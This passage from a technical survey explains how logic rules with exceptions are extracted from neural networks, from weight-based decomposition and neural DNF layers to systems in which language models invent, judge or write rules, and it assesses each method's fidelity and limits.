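A longer rule set could be more informative. If a network had separate units for beds, sinks, stoves and desks, its rules would need more conditions and probably some exceptions, but a reader could see which objects led to "home office" and dispute the choice. Elite BackProp's shared tree filter is a step in this direction, because the rules must combine it with other filters to tell a forest road from a street. Interpretability is usually measured by rule-set size, and a single unit per class does better on that measure.

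## Reading rules with exceptions from the weights

NeSyFOLD derives its rules from activations and correct labels, while the older decompositional methods start from the network's weights. If a unit's inputs can only be true or false, a program can work out the unit's rules from its weights without any training examples.

### One unit and its eight inputs

Take an invented unit that decides whether something flies. Its weights are +4 for bird, −6 for penguin and +5 for jet pack, and it is active when the weighted sum is above its threshold of 2. Three yes-or-no inputs can combine in eight ways:

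| Bird | Penguin | Jet pack | Sum | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | no |
| yes | no | no | 4 | yes |
| no | yes | no | −6 | no |
| no | no | yes | 5 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | −2 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 9 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | −1 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |

A bird that is not a penguin activates the unit with or without a jet pack, so a rule for this case can leave the jet pack out. Merging the other active rows in the same way gives three rules:

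```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
flies(X) :- jetpack(X), not penguin(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), jetpack(X).
```

The bodies are the three possible pairs from the list "bird, jet pack, not penguin", so the unit is equivalent to one M-of-N rule, "at least 2 of bird, jet pack, not penguin", with M = 2 and N = 3.

The negative weight works as an exception that other evidence can outweigh. Being a penguin cancels the effect of being a bird, and it also cancels the effect of a jet pack, but it can't cancel both at once. The same unit can also be written with abnormality predicates:

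```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- penguin(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X)   :- jetpack(X).
flies(X) :- jetpack(X), not penguin(X).
```

This program, the three flat rules and the M-of-N rule all agree with the unit on all eight inputs. So, as with rules learned from an activation table, an abnormality predicate in the extracted program is not evidence that the network itself uses exceptions.

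### Why the cases multiply, and how an ordering helps

Every added input doubles the table, because each existing row splits into one row with the new input on and one with it off. Ten inputs make 1,024 rows and twenty make more than a million. For the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the number of rows has 155 digits.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reduce the search by putting the input vectors in a partial order. The idea is easiest to see if every weight is positive. In the flying unit, replacing "penguin" with "not penguin" turns the −6 into +6 and raises the threshold by 6:

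```
4·bird + 5·jetpack + 6·(not penguin) > 8
```

One input vector is above another if it makes all the same conditions true and at least one more. Moving up can only increase the sum, so if a vector activates the unit, every vector above it does too, and if a vector fails, every vector below it also fails. The single conditions give sums of 4, 5 and 6, which all fail, so the vector with no true conditions doesn't need testing. The pairs give 9, 10 and 11, which all succeed, so the vector with all three doesn't either. The search therefore takes six tests instead of eight. The saving can be far larger with more inputs. For example, if one condition out of twenty is enough by itself, a single test shows that all 524,288 vectors containing it activate the unit.

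Pruning of this kind shortens the search, but the result can still be a long list of rules. A unit that is active when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on needs 184,756 separate rules, one for each set of ten inputs, but it can be written as a single M-of-N rule. Two sums are enough to check whether a unit has this form. Once all the weights are positive, the M smallest must add up to more than the threshold, and the M−1 largest must not. For the flying unit, the two smallest weights add up to 9, which is more than the threshold of 8, and the largest is 6.

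Most units fail this check. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, describe a 1993 algorithm by Towell and Shavlik that deals with this. It groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, removes unimportant groups and retrains, which cuts the search time from exponential to roughly cubic. But averaging changes the unit. The example from the first section, with weights 4, 3 and −2 for a, b and c and a threshold of 3.5, is active for "a and b" and for "a and not c", but not for "b and not c". If a, b and not c had equal weights, any two of them would activate the unit if one pair did, so no threshold can reproduce the original. Odense's search for M-of-N rules also accepts some error, and has a setting for how heavily it penalizes complexity.

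### Soundness and completeness

An extracted rule set is sound if the network gives every conclusion the rules derive, and complete if the rules derive every conclusion the network gives. A rule set with both properties agrees with the network on every possible input, which is much stronger than 100% fidelity on a test set. In the earlier bathtub example, a sound and complete extraction would have had to consider a tiled room without a tub, a case missing from the photographs.

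Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for regular networks, which are, roughly, networks whose weight signs are consistent enough for one ordering to work throughout. Other networks may have an output unit that adds one hidden unit and subtracts another, so new evidence can switch off an output that earlier evidence switched on. These networks always contain regular parts, so the algorithm extracts rules from each part and combines them in a way that keeps the result sound. In the 1998 technical report of the same name, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay write that they had to give up completeness to do this.

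Chaining rules can make the extracted rules incomplete. Suppose a hidden unit's activation lies between 0 and 1 and counts as active above 0.5, and the output unit is active when twice that activation exceeds 1.5. The rule "the output is active if the hidden unit is active" is unsound, because an activation of 0.6 gives only 1.2. To stay sound, an extractor has to assume the lowest value that counts as active, so it produces no rule. It therefore misses inputs that raise the hidden unit to 0.9, which do activate the output.

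Incomplete rules for a hidden unit can cause errors when other rules apply `not` to that unit. Negation as failure treats the unit as inactive whenever the program can't derive that it is active. If the unit is actually active, the program misses an exception and may draw a conclusion that the network doesn't. A sound method therefore needs separate rules for when a hidden unit is inactive.

The proofs don't guarantee short rules, either. Garcez and colleagues report very high fidelity on traditional examples and real-world problems, but networks at the time were tiny by current standards.

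Another way to prove a rule is to work with ranges of values. Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, developed validity interval analysis for this purpose and tried it on a robot arm. In the flying unit, if bird is on and nothing else is known, the sum can lie anywhere from −2 to 9. That range spans the threshold, so "bird" alone is not a valid rule. If bird is on and penguin is off, the range is 4 to 9, and the rule holds whether or not the jet pack is on. With 20 inputs, one such calculation for a rule with two conditions covers 262,144 input vectors. Ranges also suit hidden units, which rarely output exactly 0 or 1, but the ranges widen from layer to layer and can become too wide to prove a rule.

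### Neural disjunctive normal form layers

Instead of working out what an ordinary network's weights mean, researchers can restrict the weights so that they convert into rules easily. Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, use a layer whose units behave like "and" or "or". Inputs run from −1 for false to 1 for true:

```
y = tanh( sum of w(i)·x(i) + β )
β = δ · ( largest |w(i)| − sum of |w(i)| )
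```

Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The unit acts as "and" when δ = 1 and as "or" when δ = −1. A negative weight negates its condition. Suppose an "and" unit has the weights 6 for bird and −6 for penguin, so β = 6 − 12 = −6. The sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 for a sparrow and 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 for a penguin. After tanh these are almost exactly 1 and −1, so the unit computes "bird, not penguin".

A layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units has the structure of a rule set. Each "and" unit is the body of a rule, and each "or" unit collects the rules with the same head. Logicians call this structure disjunctive normal form (DNF), and the pair of layers is called a neural DNF layer. Earlier designs often multiplied truth values together, which weakens the training signal when there are many conditions. Cingillioglu and Russo avoid this, and gradually move δ from 0 to its final value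 during training.

After training, a program converts the weights to rules. It first prunes the weights, setting each to zero if doing so barely harms performance. It then picks a cut-off, changes every weight whose magnitude exceeds it to 6 or −6, and prunes again. The remaining weights translate directly into a logic program.

The conversion can change what the network computes. Suppose an "and" unit has weights of 6, 2 and 2 for conditions a, b and c, which gives β = −4. If only b is false, the sum is 2 and the unit still outputs "true". If b and c are both false, the sum is −2. The soft unit therefore computes "a, and at least one of b and c". A cut-off below 2 turns it into "a and b and c", and a cut-off above 2 turns it into "a", so neither rule matches the trained unit.

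Cingillioglu and Russo found that the conversion barely reduces accuracy when inputs are exactly true or false. Their task was to recognise hidden patterns in graphs, and the patterns in the hardest version had about 51 conditions on average. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.99. When they deliberately corrupted 15% of the training facts in the easiest version, the conversion raised accuracy from 0.89 to 1.00, probably because pruning against clean validation data removed weights that the network had learned from noise.

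Images are harder. In another set of tasks the network had to decide whether the shapes in a picture stood in a certain relation, and to learn the shapes, the relations and the rules together. These are the median accuracies on shapes it had not met in training, for a version with additional layers for invented predicates:

| Task | 1,000 examples: soft weights | 1,000 examples: rules | 5,000 examples: soft weights | 5,000 examples: rules |
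|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Between | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Occurs | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| XOccurs | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| All four tasks together | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

More data helps in most cases, but on XOccurs the rules are no better than guessing, while the soft network is nearly perfect. This is probably because the predicates now come from a neural network and take values between true and false, which the soft weights can rely on.

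Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, extended the method to tasks with many classes. Ordinary training only has to make the right class score highest. In their example, three classes score −2, 1.5 and 3, which is good if the third class is correct, but tanh turns the scores into −0.96, 0.91 and 0.995, so the second class counts as true as well. To prevent this, they add a layer during training that makes a class true only if all the others are false, and remove it before extracting the rules.

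The test data described birds of up to 200 species by attributes such as bill shape. Preprocessing gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so even the hardest task had only about 200 distinct descriptions. Still, beyond 20 species, the gap between the trained network and its discrete version grew with the number of species. Baugh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping the classes mutually exclusive when the weights are limited to three values. FastLAS, a purely symbolic learner, failed to learn any rules for 200 species.

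### Logic of Hypotheses

A suitable choice of logical operations removes the loss from rounding. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) uses Gödel logic, in which "and" is the minimum of two values between 0 and 1, "or" is the maximum, and "not x" is 1 − x. A minimum is above 0.5 exactly when both values are, a maximum is above 0.5 exactly when at least one value is, and 1 − x is above 0.5 exactly when x is below 0.5. Rounding the inputs therefore gives the same result as rounding the output, however long the formula.

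Multiplication doesn't have this property. If "bird" has the value 0.7 and "penguin" 0.3, the product for "bird, not penguin" is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which rounds to false. Rounding the inputs first gives "true and not false", which is true. The minimum is 0.7, which also rounds to true.

Learning takes place through a choice operator, written as a list in square brackets, from which training selects one item. For example, a designer who knows that birds fly but not which exception matters could write

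```
bird and [not penguin, not ostrich, true]
```

Choosing "true" means that the rule has no exception. Each item has a parameter. The program subtracts the mean of the two largest parameters from all of them and applies a sigmoid, so exactly one weight ends up above 0.5. With parameters of 2, 1 and −1, the weights are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08, and rounding them selects "not penguin", the item with weight 0.62. Gödel logic tends to get stuck during training, so the program adds random noise to the parameters at each step.

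The guarantee holds throughout training and for every input, and it covers everything from the predicates upwards. If a convolutional network supplies the predicates, their meaning still has to be worked out. In one experiment, each square of a tic-tac-toe board was a picture of a handwritten digit, and the only label was whether X had won. The best version of the model recovered the exact formula in 4 of 30 runs. Bizzaro and Daniele then had to inspect which digits activated each unit to name its predicate.

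They also compared the method with others on 12 tabular data sets, using the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The soft and discrete models both averaged 0.85. MLLP, a rule-learning network based on multiplication, scored 0.87 before rounding and 0.84 after it. An ordinary neural network scored 0.89.

Discreteness can lower a model's score even when rounding is lossless, because part of the loss is already in the soft model's score. The loss was largest on the two data sets with the most classes. On one with 26 letters, Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.77, the rounded MLLP 0.80 and the ordinary network 0.93. On chess positions with 18 classes, the scores were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.82, in the same order.

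### Decoding ordinary deep networks

Neither kind of logic layer helps with a network that somebody has already trained in the usual way. NeuroLogic, the system that Geng and colleagues developed, is meant for such networks. For each class it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a layer and find the units that are active for at least 95% of the class's inputs and that no other class shares. In a large image classifier, use the output unit of the class.
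2. In the layer before, find the units that contribute most to these, measured by the average of weight times activation.
3. Give each contributing unit a threshold. The program tries evenly spaced values and keeps the one that best separates the class from the rest.
4. Run the class's training inputs through the network and record every distinct pattern of active and inactive units. Each pattern becomes the body of a rule.

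A later step connects the units to parts of the input. For image classifiers, it does this by masking regions of the picture. The method uses the weights only in the second step, to select the units. The rules come from observed patterns, much as in learning from an activation table, and Geng and colleagues prove neither soundness nor completeness. No rule applies to an input whose pattern never occurred in training.

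On a small network that classifies 150 iris flowers by species, the result is compact. Two species have characteristic units, but versicolor has none. Its merged rule is a list of absences:

```
versicolor(X) :- not 3(X), not 4(X), not 8(X),
                 not 10(X), not 11(X).
```

The network classifies a flower as versicolor unless there is evidence for another species. The rules made the same errors as the network on both training and test flowers, but they can overlap. The virginica rule applies if units 5, 6 and 9 are active. Three virginica flowers that satisfy this rule have unit 8 inactive, so they probably satisfy the versicolor rule too, and the printed rules don't determine which rule takes precedence.

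The rules are no longer compact for larger networks. For a network with four layers of 256 units that recognises handwritten digits, NeuroLogic found about 18 relevant units per digit and recorded an average of 1,637 patterns per digit, or roughly 30,000 conditions per digit when written out. About 18 units allow more than 260,000 patterns, so NeuroLogic recorded under 1% of them. The rules classified 89.4% of test images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network.

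For ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each class has 15 units and 236 patterns on average. The rules classified 71.3% of images correctly and the network 76.1%, a small loss for a task of this size. But before any merging, the rules contain about 3.5 million conditions, more than the roughly 2 million weights in the final layer they describe.

Geng and colleagues also present much shorter rules with names, such as this one for a breed of dog:

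```
english_springer(X) :- nose(X), ears(X), legs(X).
```

They report that the rule describes all 892 pictures of English springers. That count doesn't measure how many other dogs satisfy the rule, and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds, nearly all with a nose, ears and legs. If the units' names are taken literally, the rule is complete for springers on these pictures but badly unsound. The units may well be more specific than their names, in which case the problem is with the names. In the rule for garbage trucks, one unit stands for the truck's body, although the same paper elsewhere describes that unit as responding to the road and buildings around the truck.

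Claims of exactness in recent work can apply to only one step of the process. In *From MLPs to Logic*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie describe an "exact translation" of a trained network into logic. Their program trains a decision tree to imitate the network, then converts the tree into rules. As they explain later in the paper, only the conversion is exact. On a breast cancer data set, the network was right on 94% of cases and the full set of 14 rules on 89%. Removing three rules raised the rules' accuracy to 92%, but the remaining rules may not have matched the network more closely.

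## Neural and language-model outputs as predicates for a rule learner

NeSyFOLD and the system that Geng and colleagues built both start from a network's units and look for names afterwards. In other work, a person first chooses the predicates, such as `bird` and `penguin`. A neural model then predicts which of them hold for each input, and a symbolic learner finds rules that link these facts to the labels. The intended meaning of each predicate is therefore known from the start, but the neural model may still apply `penguin` to something other than penguins.

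### Uncertain predictions as weighted examples

The simplest arrangement uses an existing classifier. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) compares its own method with FF-NSL, a system of this kind. FF-NSL's users train a neural network on inputs whose concepts people have labelled, and the network's predictions on other inputs then become examples for a symbolic learner.

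Some of those predictions will be wrong, so each example carries a weight that reflects the network's confidence. The learner, which produces answer set programs, looks for the rule set H with the lowest score:

```
score(H) = number of heads and conditions in H
           + total weight of the examples that H gets wrong
```

Suppose, for illustration, that a weight is ten times the network's confidence. The learner has found the rule that birds fly unless they are penguins, which has length 3. One photograph shows a gull over the sea, and the network mistakes it for a penguin. The label says that it flies, so the rule gets this example wrong. The learner could fix that with an exception to the exception:

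```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- penguin(X), not over_sea(X).
```

This program has length 6. If the network called the gull a penguin with a confidence of 0.2, the short rule scores 3 + 2 = 5, and the learner chooses it. With a confidence of 0.9, the short rule scores 3 + 9 = 12, and the learner chooses the longer program. The network's confident mistakes can therefore end up in the rules as exceptions, and a reader would take them for facts about birds.

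### Training perception and rules together

FF-NSL needs people to label the concepts, which is expensive. Cunnington and colleagues' system NSIL needs only the final labels and a list of the possible concepts. In one of their tasks, each input is a pair of pictures of handwritten digits, and the label is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. A 4 followed by a 7 has the label 7, and a 3 followed by a 7 has the label 16. The data has no labels for the individual digits.

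NSIL starts with rules that can produce every label but are probably wrong, then alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains the network to agree with the current rules. Suppose the current rule is addition and a pair of digits has the label 3. The digits must then be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The network's probability for the label is the sum of its probabilities for these four combinations, and training raises that sum. It takes many pairs to determine which combination is right.

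In the second step, NSIL sets weights to guide the symbolic learner's changes to the rules. In one of the paper's examples, the current rules are wrong and produce the label 3 for the combinations (0,4), (1,2) and (2,3). The predictions are wrong for 95% of the training pairs labelled 3. NSIL divides 95 by three, which gives each combination a weight of about 32 against the label 3. But the network classifies the pairs labelled 3 as a 1 and a 2 with 75% confidence, so NSIL removes the weight against (1,2) and adds a weight of 75 in its favour. The learner's next rules should therefore keep the label 3 for (1,2) and drop it for the other two.

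For the task with even and odd digits, NSIL learned these rules, shown here with clearer variable names:

```
result(First, Second, Label) :- even(First), Label = Second.
result(First, Second, Label) :- not even(First),
                                plus_nine(Second, Label).
```

NSIL's rule language allows defaults with exceptions, but this program only lists two separate cases. The experimenters had also put `even`, `not even` and `plus_nine` on the list of available relations. When Cunnington and colleagues added the other arithmetic operations and eight more relations like `plus_nine`, NSIL found the same rules, but the time rose from about 8 minutes to 16 hours.

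They compared NSIL with FF-NSL, whose network had learned from labelled digits:

| Task | Training pairs | FF-NSL | NSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 24,000 | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Sum of two digits | 1,200 | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| Even or odd first digit | 24,000 | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Even or odd first digit | 1,200 | 93.5% | 95.1% |

NSIL makes up for the missing digit labels except on the sums with little data. Cunnington and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a label narrows down the digits. A sum of 9 can come from ten pairs of digits, while in the other task a label of 7 means that the second digit is 7 and the first is even.

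### Reasoning shortcuts

A system that learns its concepts from the final labels can predict every label correctly using the wrong concepts. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

A network can learn to misread its inputs even if the rules are correct. Suppose the rule is addition and every training pair contains one even and one odd digit. The network could read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. It would read a 4 and a 7 as a 5 and a 6, which still add up to 11, and it would get every other training sum right in the same way. The error appears only when the network is given two even or two odd digits. For example, it reads two 4s as two 5s and gets 10 instead of 8.

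If the system learns the rules as well, wrong rules can compensate for wrong concepts. Suppose all the photographs show birds, the labels say whether each one flies, and penguins are the only birds that don't. These two solutions fit the labels equally well:

| What the network calls `penguin` | Learned rule |
|---|---|
| Penguins | `flies(X) :- not penguin(X).` |
| All the other birds | `flies(X) :- penguin(X).` |

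The rules have the same length, so the learner's score can't separate them either. Anyone who knows penguins can see that the second solution is wrong, but a reader might well accept it if the concepts were unfamiliar, such as features of a medical scan. The second solution also has no `not`, so a shortcut can hide that the labels follow a default with an exception.

Less restricted rules allow more shortcuts. Cunnington and colleagues mention an earlier system whose rules are a table from concepts to labels. With ten digits, any of the 3,628,800 ways of assigning their names works as well as the correct one, because the table's entries can be rearranged to match. NSIL's tasks allow far fewer shortcuts. For example, two pictures of the same digit d have the sum 2d, so under the addition rule the network has to classify each picture as d.

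Cunnington and colleagues also measured how accurately the network classified the digits themselves. With all the training data, it classified 98.9% of digits correctly on the sums and 98.6% on the other task, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on digit labels. They found a milder shortcut in another task, where the label indicates whether two elements are enough to include a member of every set in a collection. In one variant, the answer is always "no" if there are at least three sets and the number 1 occurs in any of them. The network can then get a "no" right by misreading any picture as a 1, and all the methods scored better on this variant. Label accuracy on this variant is therefore weaker evidence that the network recognises the digits.

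### A language model that invents predicates

In all these systems, a person supplies the predicates. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent them. The task is to learn rules for nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. It needs no perception, because each hand is already described symbolically by the suit and rank of its five cards. To keep the models from relying on what they know about poker, Yu and colleagues presented hands as trains, cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers. The model they asked mistook the data for a well-known puzzle about trains, but it recognised poker immediately when they used neutral names such as X1 and X2.

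For each kind of hand, the language model receives five positive and two negative examples and writes new predicates as short programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog runs them on a sample of the examples and sends the results back, sorted into positive and negative, so that the model can revise its predicates. After at most three rounds, a symbolic learner called Aleph, which cannot invent predicates itself, searches for rules that use them. For straights, which have five consecutive ranks, this was part of the result (the signs for "not" and "equals" follow the notation used above):

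```
has_consecutive_ranks(H) :- min_rank(H,Min), max_rank(H,Max),
                            Max = Min + 4,
                            not has_duplicate_rank(H).
straight(H) :- has_consecutive_ranks(H).
```

The language model wrote the first rule and Aleph found the second. The language model had invented `has_duplicate_rank` earlier for one-pair hands and reused it from a pool of successful predicates. Aleph also found a rule for the straight from 10 to ace, which the language model's definition misses because the ace is encoded as 1 in the data.

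Yu and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if it produced the correct rule. Aleph alone learned none of the nine kinds of hand when its rules couldn't refer to fixed card positions, and six when they could. Predicates invented by language models raised the success rate, averaged over seven models, to 58% without any checking, 73% when the model criticised its own work, and 80% when Prolog ran the predicates. Without the pool of earlier predicates, the 80% rate fell to 67%.

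A reader can check an invented predicate against its definition, which isn't possible for a filter called `bed1`. But the rules that Aleph learned contain no exceptions, and `not` appears only in the definitions that the language model wrote.

The set-up also makes exceptions unnecessary. The negative examples for each kind of hand come only from lower-ranked hands, so the rule for one pair is `one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).` A full house also satisfies this condition, as do two pairs, three of a kind and every other kind of hand with a repeated rank, so a definition of one pair would need exceptions for them. The rule works only if a program checks for the highest hands first and for one pair last. NeSyFOLD's decision lists have the same hidden dependence on order.

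### A language model that judges whether rules apply

Some useful predicates are hard to define in code, such as whether a tweet sounds authentic. In Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, the rules are therefore English sentences, and a language model judges whether they apply. The input is a set of labelled texts for a yes-or-no question, for example whether a review is fake or which of two tweets people shared more. The procedure is as follows:

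1. The language model reads some labelled examples and proposes rules, such as a rule that people share emotional tweets more.
2. It judges every rule on every training text, giving 1 if the rule favours "yes", −1 if it favours "no" and 0 if the rule doesn't apply.
3. The program drops rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the training texts and fits a weight β(j) to each remaining rule j by logistic regression:

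```
P(yes) = sigmoid( b + sum of β(j)·z(j) )
```

Here z(j) is the judgement on rule j and b is a constant. The program then gives the language model the 20 texts on which this formula had the largest errors, and the model revises the rules or adds new ones. The cycle runs for at most 20 rounds, and the program keeps at most ten rules.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the language model could combine the rules itself instead of leaving this to the formula. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, the averages over their six tasks are:

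| How the system reaches its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model without rules | 64.7% |
| Language model reads the rules | 70.8% |
| Language model reads the rules and their weights | 68.6% |
| Formula adds up the weighted judgements | 73.5% |

The model did worse when it saw the weights than when it saw only the rules. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are good at proposing rules and judging them one at a time, but poor at weighing them against each other.

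RLIE has no mechanism for exceptions. It only adds up the contributions of its rules, so one rule can outweigh another but cannot block it, much like the negative weight for penguins in the flying unit described earlier. Even with such a mechanism, the 20% minimum would remove most exceptions, compared with the 0.5% that Padalkar and colleagues used for `tail` in NeSyFOLD.

A small set of weights can still behave like a default with an exception. For a task about which headlines attract readers, two rules in the final set matter. One favours surprising headlines, with weight 0.039, and the other favours relatable ones, with weight 0.005. If the constant b is close to zero, the first rule determines the result whenever it applies, so the relatable headline wins unless the first rule favours the other one. A single English rule could also contain an "unless", which the language model would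 apply while judging the text, but the model outputs only a number, so a reader can't trace how it handled the exception.

### A language model that writes the rules

RLIE must call a language model for every new text it classifies. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, in which a language model writes the rules as code and the finished classifier runs without the model. A surrounding program, the harness, handles the bookkeeping using the outer loop of SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner.

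The input is a set of labelled examples, either rows of a table or texts. The harness gives every example a weight and begins with a constant vote for the negative class, which is normally the more common one. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw up to 100 training examples, favouring those with high weights, and ask the language model for one rule. The rule is a Python function that returns true for the examples it covers.
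2. Run the function on the whole training set. Let p be the total weight of the positives it covers and q the total weight of the negatives it covers.
3. If the rule separates the classes better than the constant vote would, keep it and give it the vote α. Otherwise discard it and adjust the constant.
4. Lower the weights of the covered positives and raise those of the covered negatives, so that the next rule concentrates on what the current ones get wrong.

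Apart from a tiny correction that avoids division by zero, the vote is

```
α = ½ · ln(p/q)
```

Suppose a rule covers positives with a total weight of 0.3 and negatives with a total weight of 0.1. Its vote is ½ · ln 3 ≈ 0.55. The harness multiplies the weights of the covered positives by e^(−0.55) ≈ 0.58 and those of the covered negatives by e^(0.55) ≈ 1.73. Each group now weighs about 0.17, so a second rule covering the same examples would get a vote of zero. To classify a new example, the program adds the constant to the votes of all the rules that cover it and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

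SLIPPER and CLIPPER call the constant the default rule, and every other rule votes for the positive class. The classifier therefore has one default, "negative", and each learned rule is an exception that needs enough weight to overturn it. These exceptions can't have exceptions of their own. If the positive class is "flies" and the model has written a rule for birds, no later rule can vote against penguins. The constant can only grow, which counts against all birds equally. The model would have to put "bird and not penguin" into a single function, and the procedure doesn't search for penguins separately, as FOLD-style learners do by swapping the labels.

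Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on public data sets for predicting, for example, whether a person has a high income or will have a stroke. With 1,200 training examples and the same samples of 100 per round, its average error on seven data sets was 22.5%, against 23.4% for SLIPPER. With 2,000 training examples, all available to SLIPPER, SLIPPER's error was 21.3%, against 22.2% for a version of CLIPPER that could query the full data. The language model was much more useful on texts. With 750 training examples and only word tests as conditions, CLIPPER's error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's 26.0%.

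They attribute the advantage to background knowledge, and tested this by replacing the names of the data sets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes. With 250 training examples, the average error on the tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. This small but consistent rise means that the rules partly reflect what the language model already associated with income or strokes, although the harness keeps only rules that also fit the data.

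### Rules that describe a network's errors

A rule learner can also describe where a neural network goes wrong. Treat "the network is right" as the default and collect the exceptions:

```
correct(X) :- image(X), not hard(X).
```

The learner has to find rules for `hard`, which acts as an abnormality predicate with a useful meaning. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera do this for vision models. When a model does badly on a group of images, they too describe the group as a set of exceptions.

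They built the faults in deliberately so that they knew which faults the rules should identify. They trained an object detector on 10,000 synthetic images of vehicles, of which only 0.05%, or roughly 20 vehicles, were utility bikes. In one version of the task, utility bikes belonged to the class "urban bicycle" and the similar-looking mountain bikes to "sports bicycle", and the trained detector tended to confuse the two. It made no such mistakes when similar vehicles shared a class.

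Collevati and colleagues then ran the detector on 2,500 new images with equal numbers of each vehicle. For the class "urban bicycle", an image is a positive example if the detector misclassified at least one such bicycle, and a negative example if it classified all of them correctly. The facts come from a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. The program that draws a synthetic image also supplies its scene graph, but a photograph's scene graph has to come from other software, which may make mistakes.

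They gave these examples to three symbolic learners: Popper, FastLAS and FOLD-R++, an older relative of FOLD-SE. Popper found three rules, written here with different variable names:

```
hard(X) :- contains(X,V), south(V), utility(V).
hard(X) :- contains(X,V), north(V), utility(V).
hard(X) :- contains(X,W), contains(X,V), small(V), metal(V),
           southeast(W), utility(W).
```

Under the first two rules, an image is hard if it contains a utility bike facing south or north. None of the three rules has an exception. FOLD-R++ can learn exceptions, and FastLAS can use `not` with predicates the user has listed. In a sample FastLAS output, purple utility bikes are hard if they are not large and do not face east or southeast.

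The built-in fault affected all utility bikes, whatever their colour or direction, so the extra conditions in the learned rules need explaining. The direction conditions may reflect a real effect, since a bicycle seen end-on shows little of its frame. The small metal object in the third rule seems more likely to be a coincidence in the data. Collevati and colleagues handle such details by counting how often each attribute occurs across all the learned rules and combining the most common ones into a simpler rule. This is sensible, but the simpler rule may not match any that a learner produced.

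They then trained the detector further on added images that matched the selected rules, and it made considerably fewer mistakes. This is good evidence that the rules picked out images that were hard for the detector, though more pictures of any utility bikes would presumably have helped too. The rules describe which images the detector gets wrong but don't explain how it reaches the wrong class.

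### The world, the labels or the model

The source of the labels determines what a learned set of rules can be faithful to. NSIL, RLIE and CLIPPER learn from labels in a data set, so their rules describe regularities in those labels. These rules can be misleading about the world even when the labels are correct. In the hospital example from the first section, a rule classifying the deadly symptoms as safe would have fitted correct records of who survived.

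Rules learned with the help of a neural network do not necessarily describe that network. *LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) learns rules that separate 152 people with Alzheimer's disease from 152 healthy people by the strength of connections between brain regions. A statistical model first selects the most relevant connections, and FastLAS then learns rules over these from the patients' diagnoses. In one version, the statistical model is a graph neural network that takes the network of brain connections as input. A separate program finds the connections that mattered most for each patient, and FastLAS receives the ones this program selects most often.

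The rules offer little support for Andrews and colleagues' claim that this kind of learning "can deepen our understanding of GNN [graph neural network] behaviour". FastLAS received a list of connections from the network but none of its predictions, so a rule could use a connection in the opposite way from the network without anyone noticing. The most accurate version took its connections from a decision tree and used no neural network.

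The rules about vehicles lie between these cases. An image counts as hard if the detector's output differs from the true class, so the rules depend on both. Correcting a wrong label in the test data can make an image stop being hard even though the detector hasn't changed.

### When the model supplied the labels

If the labels are a model's own answers, the rules can be about the model. Townsend and colleagues did this when they trained ERIC's last step on the network's outputs, and the same approach works for a language model's judgements. Take an invented example in which a language model reads 1,000 short stories and says whether the main character did something wrong. For each story, someone also records whether a promise was broken and whether there was an emergency. A symbolic learner finds this:

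```
wrong(X) :- breaks_promise(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- emergency(X).
```

Because the model supplied the verdicts, the learned rules are a theory of the model's verdicts, and their fidelity can be tested on new stories. If people had supplied the verdicts, the rules would be a theory of how those people judge promises. The data can't establish whether breaking a promise in an emergency is in fact acceptable.

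The model might also supply the facts, as in RLIE, where a language model judges whether a rule applies. The rules then connect two sets of outputs from the same model, its facts and its verdicts. The model may label a situation an emergency partly because it has already excused the character. A learned exception for emergencies would then look like a moral principle, although the "emergency" label would mostly restate the verdict.

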